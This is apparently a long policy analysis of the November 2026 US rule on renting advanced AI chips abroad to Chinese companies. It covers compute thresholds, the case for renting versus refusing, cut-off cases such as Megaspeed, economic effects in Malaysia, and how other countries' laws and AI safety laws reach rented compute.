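The November 2026 rule falls between the first two rows because it counts linked data centres together, but not everything a provider owns. Extending it to everything a provider owns would be fairly easy, since a company knows what it rents out and to whom.

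To count compute across providers, someone has to collect the figures. An agency could keep the control threshold at 12,000,000 TPP but ask providers to report any restricted customer with more than, say, 1,000,000 TPP, or about 63 H100s. If three providers each reported 5,000,000 TPP for subsidiaries of the same company, the agency would see a total of 15,000,000 TPP, which is above the control threshold. With a lower reporting threshold, the agency would miss less capacity but have more reports to read.

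The rule would then need to say who has to apply for a licence. It would be unfair to penalise a provider because its customer had signed a contract with another provider without its knowledge. US export law already partly addresses this, since the licence requirement depends on "knowledge". The agency could notify all three providers of the total and give them time to apply or reduce what they supply. It could also ask the customer to declare all its rentals, since only the customer is sure to know them. The agency could then compare the declaration with the providers' reports.

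Adding up the compute used by a whole corporate group also has drawbacks. Alibaba's online shops and its language-model team may rent chips for unrelated reasons, but their use would be counted as one project. Resellers can cause double counting, because the chips' owner and the reseller may both report the same chips. An agency could avoid this by counting only the chips supplied to the final customer.

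A simple total is easier to apply than a measure that discounts chips that are far apart. Distant chips are less useful for training one model, but how much less depends on methods that are improving quickly. They are just as good as nearby chips for answering users' questions or running separate experiments.

Rahman recommends setting registration thresholds for a cluster's memory as well as its speed, because memory limits how large a model each site can train. TPP doesn't measure memory. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100 but 141 gigabytes of memory instead of 80, so a cluster of H200s has about 1.8 times the memory of an H100 cluster with the same TPP. Rahman also suggests tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and examining companies' accounts, which would help where the reported totals are incomplete.

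### A low threshold or a high one

If BIS raised its threshold tenfold, to 120 million TPP, a company could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in under two weeks, or finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a little over a year, without anyone needing a licence. INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta, at about 92 million TPP, would be exempt.

If BIS instead adopted the strictest published proposal, 16 H100s, the threshold would be about 250,000 TPP. A cluster that size would need more than 16 years to repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run. Providers would have to trace the owners of many small companies to prevent training that those companies could not do anyway. However, the lower threshold would also cover some fine-tuning and the use of clusters to run large models.

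The same disagreement has come up over a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted, which would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Sacks argued in a post that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) gives that worry some support, forecasting that between 103 and 306 models will have passed that threshold by the end of 2028.

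Anthropic argues that a higher threshold misses capable models. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 alone had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, outside regulation, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. By the company's figures, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt most of the Claude models it released in 2026, which supports his main point.

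A low threshold is easier to justify in an export rule than in a general safety law. The safety law would apply to all of Sacks's start-ups, but the November 2026 rule requires licences only for customers headquartered in the listed countries. Other customers have the smaller burden of proving who they are. If the threshold is too low, BIS can still approve harmless applications after some delay, but if it is too high, a developer may already have the weights by the time BIS notices.

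### Should the threshold move?

A fixed threshold covers more customers over time as computing gets cheaper and companies use more of it. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity of the largest single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little over threefold growth per year. Epoch AI concludes that regulators must either deal with a growing number of models or raise their thresholds.

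*The Closing Window* reaches the opposite conclusion, that regulators must lower their thresholds as training becomes more efficient, because developers will be able to build dangerous models with less compute. If a single consumer chip were ever enough to build one, governing AI through compute would probably become impossible.

They disagree because they are trying to keep different things constant. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival can raise the threshold as its own companies advance, since it cares about the gap. One that wants to stop anyone from building a model that helps make biological weapons needs to lower the threshold, because the danger doesn't shrink when better models appear elsewhere. BIS gives both kinds of reasons. It wants to limit Chinese companies' access to advanced computing, and it names weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks among the risks.

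Lowering the threshold in step with efficiency would quickly become impractical, because BIS would soon have to license clusters that fit in a small office. If efficiency rose sixfold each year, a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP would have to fall to 2,000,000 after one year and about 333,000 after two, or roughly 21 H100s. Even if efficiency rose only threefold each year, the threshold would fall to about 84 H100s in two years.

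Periodic review is more practical than a permanent number or an automatic formula. BIS could compare the threshold each year with what recent models needed, how much customers typically rent, and how well distributed training works. The main drawback is uncertainty for providers, whose contracts often run for several years. A rental that needs no licence when the customer signs could need one a year later. BIS could announce changes well in advance and give existing contracts a fixed period to adjust, as it did with the 90 days in the November 2026 rule. But a provider that has borrowed money to build a data centre would want much longer.

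## Is it safer to rent compute to a rival under supervision or to refuse it?

A government that won't sell its best chips to a rival still has to decide whether to let the rival rent them. A provider can end a rental, whereas a sold chip can't be recalled, but the customer may have trained its model and downloaded it before anyone decides to cut off access. Whether renting is safer than refusing depends on who runs the data centre, how soon someone would notice a problem, and what the rival would use instead.

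### The case for renting

In August 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia would pay the US government 15% of its revenue from H20 chip sales in China. A RAND commentary, *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025), proposed keeping the chips and renting out their computing power instead. A provider can shut off access at any stage and use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to look for customers connected to the Chinese military. American companies would also earn money twice, first when Nvidia sells the chips to a cloud company and again when that company charges rent. RAND added that every renewal is a chance to negotiate, whereas a company that buys chips replaces them only every three or four years.

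The point about renewals is doubtful in practice. Noah Tan notes in a May 2026 article for the Carnegie Endowment that Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity for five to seven years. These customers would renegotiate less often than a buyer replaces its chips. A customer can also have leverage over its provider, as Alibaba probably did over Megaspeed if it paid the deposits and held the collateral described earlier.

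A government can still intervene in the middle of a contract, as BIS did in November 2026. Tan reports the argument that the United States can use this power only once, so it should wait until China's AI becomes more threatening. "Only once" is too strong, because BIS reviews licences case by case and can become stricter or more lenient. But a customer that has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips may not come back when the United States reverses its decision.

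Renting might also help American intelligence agencies. US law lets them collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad. Tan notes that providers are technically able to monitor workloads, although they generally say they don't. How much the agencies learn this way is not public.

Nvidia's argument is about its CUDA software platform, which has had nearly two decades of development. Developers who build on CUDA tend to keep using Nvidia's chips. The think tank CNAS (2025) accepted that this creates some dependence but called it an "illusion" that chip sales could trap China in the American system. Renting creates the same software habit without giving the customer a chip, so anyone who finds Nvidia's argument convincing has a reason to prefer renting to selling.

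Other supporters worry about who builds the world's data centres. An opinion article in DC Journal argues that if American companies avoid compliant cloud business in Southeast Asia, Huawei will take that business and gain control over technical standards. The article favours data centres where the provider verifies users, logs their access and cuts off anyone who breaks the rules.

### The case for refusing

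Representative Lawler, who sponsored the House's Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in US export controls. Representative John Moolenaar said in the statement from the Select Committee on the CCP that the November rule would help protect America's lead in AI. The main argument is that a ban on selling a chip to a Chinese company achieves much less if the company can rent the chip and train the same model on it.

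The ability to cut off a customer is useful only if someone uses it in time. The GB300 chips that Megaspeed apparently ordered for Alibaba could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in about 65 days. BIS gave existing data centres 90 days to get a licence, which is long enough for a customer with a cluster of that size to start and finish such a run and send the weights home.

Supervision is also limited in what it can detect. The methods tested in the experiments described earlier could usually distinguish training from other work but could not identify what a model was for, so a provider might monitor a military project for months and mistake it for work on an ordinary language model.

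Supporters of renting reply that many rentals are small. Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips were enough to fine-tune a frontier model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. Tan understates what such a cluster can do. Under the assumptions used earlier, it could repeat DeepSeek-V3's training run in about two and a half weeks, though a run of 10^26 operations would take well over a year.

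Refusing might also give the United States more leverage in negotiations with China. Tan notes that the Trump administration kept U.S. access to Chinese rare earths partly by agreeing to suspend new export controls. Beijing has less reason to make concessions to get chips if its companies can already use better ones abroad.

However, refusing to rent compute to China is hard to reconcile with selling it H200s. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the January 2026 policy could let Chinese companies buy just under a million of them. Together, those chips would have more than 1,000 times the computing power that triggers the rule on rentals. The institute also warns that the United States has little leverage over chips once they are in China. Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senator Elizabeth Warren have attacked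 the administration's willingness to negotiate over chip controls, a position at least consistent with opposing rentals.

### Selling, renting abroad and renting at home

| | Sell the chip to China | Rent it out in a third country | Rent it out in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the US government end its use? | Hardly | Yes, if the provider or its government cooperates | Yes, but the November rule gives it no licence to refuse |
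| What can it see? | Mostly what the buyer reports | What the provider and host government share | Potentially the provider's records and some intelligence |
| Who earns money? | Nvidia, plus the US government through a 25% tariff on H200s | Nvidia, then usually a foreign provider | Nvidia, then a provider in the United States |
| Who holds the hardware? | The customer, who can take it apart or resell it | A company that might divert it | A company within reach of US inspectors |

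Renting at home is the best of the three options for the United States in every row, although the customer can still take the weights back to its own country. RAND also seems to have had this option in mind, since its examples of providers were Amazon and Microsoft. Most of the rentals that alarmed Congress were in the middle column, through companies such as Megaspeed.

The November rule is therefore closer to RAND's proposal than its supporters' speeches suggest. It restricts large rentals abroad but not in the United States. The supervision is missing, because the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal for KYC checks never became law. The customers RAND has in mind may not cooperate either. If Chinese companies rent abroad partly to avoid American surveillance, supervised rental would tend to attract the customers with the least to hide.

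If a government mainly fears that a particular customer will train a dangerous model, refusal is safer, because supervision cannot retrieve a model once it has been trained. If the government wants to slow a rival's whole AI industry while learning about that industry, renting out limited amounts of domestic compute is a reasonable alternative, provided somebody checks the customers.

### What happens when a provider cuts off a customer?

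In the best-documented case, the US blacklisted Megaspeed, and within days the data-centre company DayOne told its lenders that it was ending its contracts with Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix had rented 18 megawatts, according to *DayOne ends Megaspeed unit contracts as Nvidia chip-smuggling probe deepens* (2026), a Bloomberg story that cites unnamed people. Reuters said in *DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story.

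Eighteen megawatts could power roughly 14,000 H100s, nearly 20 times BIS's threshold. But DayOne (2026) had announced in October that customers had booked 2.3 gigawatts, so it was giving up less than 1% of its bookings. Dropping its largest customer, probably ByteDance, would be a much harder decision.

The effect on the people using the chips is unclear. DayOne supplied the building and the power, so Speedmatrix could in principle move its servers elsewhere. Malaysia has made that harder by advising data centres not to host or serve any of the seven blacklisted companies, according to CNA's *Malaysia advises data centres to cut links with US blacklisted firms* (2026). *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix also ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a different Johor site, owned by YTL. If YTL kept serving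 Speedmatrix, Alibaba might lose very little.

This case is good evidence that a government can make providers drop a customer quickly. DayOne acted on a public list, though, so the case doesn't show that providers will notice misuse themselves. There seems to be no public case of a provider stopping a Chinese company's training run because of its own monitoring.

Even a successful cut-off may only interrupt training, because a developer that keeps a recent checkpoint outside the data centre can resume on other chips. The developer loses the work done since that checkpoint and the time it takes to find another cluster.

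### Do refused customers turn to Chinese chips?

If refusing to rent only moved Chinese developers onto Chinese chips, the United States would lose the business and strengthen a competitor. Tan mentions the risk that cloud controls would lead Beijing to speed up its chipmaking efforts. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society has gone further, calling for loosening the chip controls to cover only the most advanced products.

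Asia Society's *America's Technology Siege Is Working* argues, against Triolo, that people exaggerate both the speed and the quality of China's substitution. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner adds that China has spent more than $150 billion on its chip industry since 2014, starting long before the AI chip controls. This is a good reply to the claim that the controls caused the effort, but they may still have made it larger.

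As of 2025, Chinese developers still relied heavily on American hardware. That December, AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* reported that they had used US chips to train 100 of the 103 models in one year's count. The count doesn't show where those chips were or who owned them.

Supply was a large part of the reason. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend AI chips that year. Its leading model at the time, the Ascend 910C, had about 80% of an H100's 16-bit speed on paper, so the year's output would have equaled at most about 160,000 H100s. Megaspeed alone imported the equivalent of more than 200,000 H100s in under three years. Huawei has since announced faster chips, so these figures are a poor guide to 2027.

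When a manufacturer can already sell everything it makes, extra customers don't immediately lead to extra chips. Alibaba could outbid another Chinese company for Huawei's chips, but China's total supply would stay the same until Huawei could expand production. Refusing rentals should therefore reduce the computing power available to Chinese companies at first, and encourage investment in Chinese chips over several years. People who disagree about whether Chinese chips would replace rented compute are often talking about different periods.

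H200 sales are a useful test of whether offering American chips keeps China dependent on them. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the US government granted licences in May 2026, but H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. Nvidia said the licences had attracted little interest. Beijing has been pressing its companies to use Chinese chips, so it seems willing to give up some performance for independence.

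Chinese companies were paying billions to use newer Nvidia chips in Malaysia, so weak demand for the older H200 doesn't show that they no longer want Nvidia's products. Renting abroad let them avoid Beijing's pressure as well as Washington's controls. So it probably took some demand away from Huawei, as Nvidia's argument predicts, without changing the Chinese government's plans.

Broad restrictions could also push lawful customers in third countries towards Chinese cloud services, Charles Mok argued in The Diplomat in July, according to Gear Live. Tan reports that Chinese providers were very short of domestic AI chips to export as of May 2026, which limits how many customers they could take. The danger would grow if that shortage ended while the American checks remained slow and expensive.

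### Who loses money?

Southeast Asian providers, especially Malaysia's, have the most to lose. Malaysia approved 123.5 billion ringgit (roughly $30 billion) of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, which was 35.2% of all the investment it approved (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026). The day after BIS released the rule, shares in Malaysia's MN Holdings fell by as much as 19% (EconoTimes, *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule*, 2026).

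Johor had 2,632 megawatts of data-centre capacity in operation in November, and only 0.7% of its rentable space was empty, the lowest rate among the main Asia-Pacific markets. Caixin's *中资租户占比高 美国算力新规冲击柔佛算力枢纽* (2026) reports these figures along with a warning from the credit-rating company S&P that some operators may have to find new customers. The low vacancy rate is a weaker sign than usual that this would be easy, because it partly reflects demand from the Chinese companies that may have to leave.

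A property consultant told Mustaffa that projects relying heavily on Chinese customers could struggle to get funding. A former project manager in Shanghai thought that up to half of the capacity already signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". He is a single unnamed source, and he also said that operators reserve electricity well before they have customers, so some of that capacity might never have been built anyway.

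Malaysia may have trouble replacing Chinese customers with American ones, because President Trump announced a plan in November to restrict US companies from building data centres overseas. The Malaysian firm Kenanga Research estimates that the plan could affect about 10% of Malaysia's planned capacity, according to Xinhua's *Data center projects in Malaysia likely affected by U.S. reshoring* (2026). Kenanga doesn't expect the details to become clear until 2027.

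American cloud companies are in a better position because the November rule largely spares them. Nvidia loses some of its sales to overseas providers, but the revenue it loses depends on whether other customers buy those chips instead. When chips are scarce, renting them to Alibaba displaces a rental to someone else, so not all the revenue RAND counts is additional. AI Frontiers makes the stronger claim that exporting chips can leave American developers short of them.

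Industry groups have mostly argued about trust in American products. In September 2026, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, OpenAI and Google, joined other groups in a letter opposing the chip-tracking bill. They wrote that even "the impression of deepening U.S. government control" was harmful. Foreign providers would probably agree if an American rule made them lose their largest customer.

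Chinese retaliation could do far more damage than the loss of rent. After the United States extended its controls to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths. Tan notes that China makes 93% of the world's magnets, which American weapons makers need. *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (Global Times, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" if Washington persisted with the November rule. The foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion", according to *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion'* (蔺, 2026). Both ministries have objected to other export controls in similar terms, so these statements don't show how much this rule will hurt.

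### Customers with no military link

The rule's licence requirement applies to Chinese companies whatever they do, apart from running recommender systems. Suppose a Chinese carmaker has a subsidiary in Singapore that wants to rent 1,000 H100s in Japan to train driver-assistance software. The provider needs a licence, even if neither the carmaker nor its subsidiary has ever worked with an army. The Bureau of Industry and Security justifies this breadth by pointing out that the same computing power can support weapons development, cyber-espionage and disinformation.

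Case-by-case review lets BIS approve the carmaker, but keeping 1,000 H100s idle during a 90-day wait would cost about $4.3 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A large manufacturer can afford that more easily than a start-up. A provider may also prefer a customer that needs no licence.

Most universities and small companies rent far fewer than 760 H100s, so the threshold should protect them. This protection is less certain if a provider counts the chips rented by all its Chinese customers together. A laboratory in Beijing with 64 chips could then lose access because Alibaba rents thousands in the same building.

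The rule can also affect users with no ties to China. If licence delays leave Malaysian providers short of chips, a Malaysian university may have to rent from an exempt American company.

The American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls Balancing National Security and AI Innovation* predicts that the Remote Access Security Act and a related bill would limit AI development in the United States as well as abroad if Congress passes them. The extent would depend on the regulations BIS writes, because the House bill grants the power to regulate rentals without saying which ones need a licence.

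A narrower rule covering only customers with military ties could spare more lawful users, but providers would struggle to identify those customers. BIS could reduce the burden without having to solve that identification problem, either by approving each customer for several years at a time or by promising decisions within a fixed time.

### What would count as success?

When BIS announced the rule, it did not say how much computing power Chinese companies were getting remotely, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) points out. Without a starting figure, nobody can say how much the rule has reduced it. Falling share prices in Malaysia measure the harm to providers and refused licences measure how busy BIS is, but neither measures the effect on Chinese AI.

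A better measure is how much the restrictions delay a developer. If a developer loses a share *s* of its computing power, even after replacing what it can, the same work takes 1 ÷ (1 − *s*) times as long, so losing half doubles the time.

Alternatively, the developer can wait for more efficient training methods. If these cut the compute needed by a factor of *g* each year, the wait to make up for the loss is

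delay in years = ln(1 ÷ (1 − *s*)) ÷ ln *g*

| Share lost | Time for the same work | Delay if *g* = 6 | Delay if *g* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 times as long | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 50% | Twice as long | 5 months | 8 months |
| 90% | 10 times as long | 15 months | 25 months |

The sixfold figure is Ho and colleagues' estimate, discussed earlier, and threefold is at the low end of other estimates. The share of Chinese AI training that runs on rented chips is unknown, so the rule could plausibly cause a delay of weeks or many months. The formula also doesn't account for the compute developers need to discover better methods, so a large loss of compute could cause a longer delay than the table shows.

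We can also describe this loss as a higher cost. If a company has to use chips that cost twice as much per operation, its budget pays for half as much training, as in the second row of the table. The company can then accept a smaller model, spend more or wait.

Refusing to rent compute to a Chinese company may not slow its training. A company that loses 30% of its computing power could absorb the whole loss by cutting back its chatbot service and keep training as before. The refusal would then reduce the number of people using Chinese AI, which may matter commercially, without making any Chinese model worse.

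Phillips-Robins and Tan (2026), in *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China*, propose judging export policy by whether America's total compute stays ahead, rather than by whether China's chips are a generation behind. That is a better test than comparing individual chips, because many slower chips can do the work of a few fast ones. Renting complicates the count, because a chip in Virginia that ByteDance rents adds to America's total if counted by location but to China's if counted by use. Counting by use makes more sense for judging who can train the best models.

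### Separating the rule from the chip controls

The effects of limiting chip sales and limiting chip rentals depend on each other. Chinese companies rent abroad largely because they can't buy the best chips. CSET warned in 2023 that this could become common if the gap between Chinese and foreign chips grew. A limit on renting would achieve very little if the United States let these companies buy freely, and a ban on sales achieves less when renting is easy. One therefore can't measure the effect of each control separately and add the two together.

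BIS introduced its rule on renting in late 2026, together with new licences for chips going to five countries. The US blacklisted Megaspeed a week later, and around the same time AI shares fell and the administration proposed keeping American data centres at home. If Chinese companies rent less compute in Malaysia in 2027, any of these other changes could be part of the reason.

Comparing countries would help. The rule on large rentals to Chinese companies applies in both Japan and Malaysia, but only Malaysia is on the list of five countries. A fall in Chinese rentals in Japan would be better evidence of the rental rule's effect. A steeper fall in Malaysia would suggest that the extra licence, the blacklisting or both had an effect. Rentals in the United States face neither requirement, so a rise there would show that some customers had moved.

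The comparison would be imperfect, because companies leaving Malaysia might move to Japan, which would hide part of the fall there. It would also need figures on how much computing power Chinese customers rent in each country, which providers don't publish. BIS could collect them from licence applications abroad, but it has no equivalent source for data centres in the United States.

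## How do other countries and AI safety laws reach rented compute?

When a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia from a provider based in Singapore, all three countries have some claim over the deal. So does the United States, which regulates the chips wherever they are. One of these countries may require something that another forbids.

| Government | Connection to the deal | What it can demand |
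|---|---|---|
| United States | The chips come from American technology | A licence, and checks on who owns the customer |
| Malaysia | The building and the chips are there | Inspections, company records, and a permit if the chips leave |
| Singapore | The provider has its head office there | Honest statements to suppliers, and care with personal data |
| China | The customer has its head office there | That nobody carries out foreign measures it has declared improper |

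### How the United States claims a foreign-made chip

The US claim depends on the foreign direct product rule. Under the text published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, a foreign-made item comes under US export law if it meets three conditions:

1. It is an advanced chip on the US control list, or a listed computer or component of that kind.
2. It is the direct product of certain controlled technology or software, or it comes from a factory that is itself such a product. One major piece of equipment in the factory is enough.
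3. Someone in the transaction knows that it is "destined to any location worldwide".

The third condition excludes almost nothing, because BIS extended it to the whole world in the AI Diffusion Rule and kept that scope in November 2026.

H100s made in Taiwan stay under US law after a Malaysian company buys them. BIS doesn't require a licence for every sale, but it has the power to. If the owner later rents the chips to Alibaba, the United States is regulating a contract between two foreign companies for the use of chips in Malaysia.

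Governments usually base jurisdiction on where something happens or on people's nationality. Claims based on the origin of goods have long caused conflict. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology. The European Community protested that goods and technology have no nationality in international law. A Dutch court then ordered Sensor Nederland, the local subsidiary of an American company, to deliver its goods despite the US ban. The administration lifted the controls that November.

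A court in Kuala Lumpur could in principle order a provider to honour its contract with Alibaba. But the provider would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips, which is the main reason the US claim has force. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security threatens to add foreign companies involved in evasion to the Entity List or temporarily ban them from receiving exports, so a provider could win its case at home and still lose its supplier.

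### What a provider may not be allowed to disclose

To get a licence, a provider has to tell BIS about its customer. Several countries restrict what it can say.

The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, covers the names and addresses of a customer's directors and owners. Under Article 48, a foreign authority's demand for personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance, though the provider may still transfer the data if it has another lawful ground. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, similarly requires cloud providers to take steps to prevent foreign governments from accessing non-personal data held in the EU when that would conflict with European or national law. This could cover a customer's files and perhaps some usage logs.

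These laws are more of a delay than a barrier, because a provider can ask for the customer's consent in the contract, or decline to serve a customer who won't give it.

Chinese law is harder to work around. Article 36 of China's Data Security Law forbids organisations in China from giving data stored there to foreign courts or law-enforcement bodies without government approval. As a result, a customer may be unable to send ownership records from Hangzhou to a provider in Singapore that needs them, at least if they are meant for a US investigation.

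China also issued two decrees in April 2026 that could penalise the provider for obeying Washington. Decree 835 is about "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", meaning foreign laws that China thinks reach too far. According to Reed Smith's *China issues regulations on countering foreign improper extraterritorial jurisdiction*, it works in stages:

1. Legal officials decide whether a foreign measure is improper. They consider, among other things, whether the foreign country has a genuine connection to the conduct and whether the measure harms Chinese interests.
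2. They may announce the finding. From then on, no organisation or individual may carry out the measure or help to do so.
3. They can send a prohibition order to a particular company.
4. A Chinese company that suffers a loss can sue whoever carried out the measure, in a Chinese court.
5. The government can put foreign companies that take part on a "Malicious Entity List", freeze their assets in China, fine them and restrict their trade with China.

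Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) explains that under China's Decree 834 on supply chains, foreign companies that disrupt supply to Chinese companies face investigation and countermeasures, including investment bans. Ending Alibaba's access to its rented chips might count as disruption.

How much Decree 835 matters here depends on whether China uses it against chip controls. White & Case's *China issues new countering improper extraterritorial jurisdiction regulations* points out that it names no foreign measures. The decree leaves the choice of measures to later decisions. On 2 May 2026 China's commerce ministry issued a blocking order against US sanctions on five Chinese companies, but those sanctions concerned Iranian oil, and the ministry relied on older laws. After the November rule, China's foreign ministry accused Washington of "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's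 *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The phrase is close to the decree's language, but the spokesperson announced no finding under the decree.

If China made a finding, a provider with staff and customers in Shanghai would face serious penalties whichever government it obeyed. A Malaysian company with no business in China could ignore a Chinese court more easily, unless it buys its transformers or cooling equipment there. Some providers would probably avoid the choice by letting Chinese contracts expire and giving a commercial reason.

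### Malaysia controls chips that leave

Malaysia introduced a permit requirement for advanced AI chips on 14 July 2025. It covers exports, transit and transshipment (moving goods between vessels on the way to their destination), as MLex's *Malaysia requires permit for export, transshipment, transit of US-made AI chips* (2025) reports. The legal basis is a catch-all section of the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which lets the government control items not on its published list.

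An exporter checks whether its product meets the technical specifications in the directive. If it does, and the shipment might involve a restricted activity, the exporter sends an assessment form to the trade ministry at least 30 days ahead. The ministry decides whether the shipment needs a permit. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* reports that the ministry described the measure as a way to stop people getting around controls on American chips, but drafted it to cover chips from any country. Huawei's fastest chips could therefore need a permit too.

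The Malaysian application must include a re-export licence from the chip's country of origin, according to Donovan & Ho's *MITI Directive on Export, Transshipment and Transit of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Chips*. For Nvidia's chips this is presumably a US licence, so a US refusal would also stop the Malaysian application. It is less clear what an exporter should attach when the United States doesn't require a licence for the shipment. The ministry gave a practical reason for helping to enforce another country's rules. It advised businesses to respect global obligations "to avoid secondary sanctions", which are penalties on outsiders who deal with a sanctioned party, according to Bernama's *Malaysia requires permits for US-origin AI chip exports to tighten regulations*.

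The permit began as a stopgap while Malaysia considered adding the chips to its regular list. The permit was still in force in July 2026, when Malaysia reported it to the World Trade Organization as a licensing requirement for "unlisted strategic goods" (WTO, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)*, 2026).

The Malaysian permit doesn't affect rentals, because no chip leaves the country. It addresses smuggling through Malaysia by giving customs officers an offence to investigate under Malaysian law.

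Malaysia first responded to the November rule by telling data centres to follow it. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, planned to inform all 117 approved data-centre projects of the requirements. He first wanted the United States to clarify how the rule applies to licensing and to services for third parties. He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants had re-exported chips illegally, and that it would need to see their shipping manifests before accusing anyone.

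Manifests are the right evidence for a re-export, but a data centre that rents 10,000 chips to a Chinese company ships nothing that a manifest would list. A minister's advice is also much weaker than a law. A Malaysian provider that ignores the November rule without moving its chips breaks US regulations but not Malaysia's permit requirement. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, so its government has good reasons both to satisfy the US government and to avoid writing the American rule into Malaysian law.

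### Singapore prosecutes lies

Singapore has instead used its own fraud law. Its government told Parliament in February 2025 that it is not legally obliged to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, though it expects companies to take them into account. Later that month, prosecutors charged three men with fraud, accusing them of deceiving server suppliers about where the equipment would end up. The charge didn't depend on US law, because lying to a supplier for gain is a crime in Singapore regardless of why the supplier asked.

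This works only when someone has lied. If a Singaporean provider truthfully tells Nvidia that it will rent the chips to ByteDance, there is no false statement to prosecute.

After the November rule, two Singaporean ministries said they "do not condone" companies using their links with Singapore to get around other countries' laws, including export controls. According to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026), the ministries were also discussing "trusted access" with US officials so that legitimate Singaporean companies could keep getting chips. That could mean faster licences for companies that pass certain checks, but the ministries didn't give details.

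Cooperation between Singapore and the US has been uneven. Ng (2026), in *S'pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking 'trusted access' for legitimate businesses*, reports that Singapore's home affairs ministry complained that the US Justice Department and FBI did little to help its investigations despite repeated requests. The complaint was mainly about a case involving the server maker Super Micro. Much of the evidence in these cases, including what the seller asked and what the buyer answered, is in the other country.

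Singapore has also extended its cybersecurity law to major cloud and data-centre companies. The 2024 amendments provide for security standards and incident reports, which are intended to prevent hacking and outages. A provider can comply fully and still rent all its chips to a Chinese developer.

### Is cloud access an export in Japan, the Gulf or the EU?

Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act controls exports of goods and the supply of controlled technology to people abroad. The chips that Tencent reportedly uses in Osaka stay in Japan, so no goods are exported. Technology in this law means information for designing, making or using a controlled item, and includes software. Computing power alone doesn't easily fit that definition, but a provider that also supplied controlled software might need permission. Japan appears to have no equivalent of the US rule on large rentals.

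The EU's dual-use regulation, which applies to goods and technology with both civilian and military uses, also doesn't clearly reach rented compute. It defines exports to include making controlled software or technology available electronically to someone outside the EU. A provider in Finland that lets a company in Beijing run its own program on Finnish chips isn't obviously doing that. Authorities can require authorisation for "technical assistance", but mainly when it would support weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses.

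The EU's October 2025 sanctions package against Russia restricted rented compute directly. It banned European companies from supplying high-performance computing, including computing on GPUs, to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia, and it banned access to platforms for training AI models. Sanctions can prohibit a service by name, so the EU didn't have to decide whether computing power is an export. The ban also has no threshold like BIS's 12,000,000 TPP. It is a good model for a government that wants to control rentals directly, but it covers only people and companies within EU jurisdiction. A Malaysian provider with no European business can ignore it, whereas the US rule applies to the chip wherever it is located.

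Gulf governments have mostly accepted the conditions that Washington attaches to chip sales. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved sales of up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, subject to security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can limit remote users regardless of local export law. However, US export licences are confidential, so outsiders can't check which users these two licences exclude.

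Saudi Arabia has also considered giving up some of its jurisdiction. A draft law published in April 2025 would let foreign governments and companies set up data centres on Saudi soil that operate under another country's law. This would make it easier to decide whose disclosure rules apply, but harder for Saudi Arabia to inspect what customers do.

### Safety laws follow the developer

All the rules described so far depend on where a chip is, where it came from or who its user is. AI safety laws apply to developers of powerful models, including developers that own their chips and have no foreign connections.

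The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. That takes about 3,200 H100s running for 90 days at 40% of peak speed, roughly four times as many chips as the BIS threshold. The developer, which the Act calls the "provider", has to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It can argue that its model is an exception. Otherwise, it has to test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

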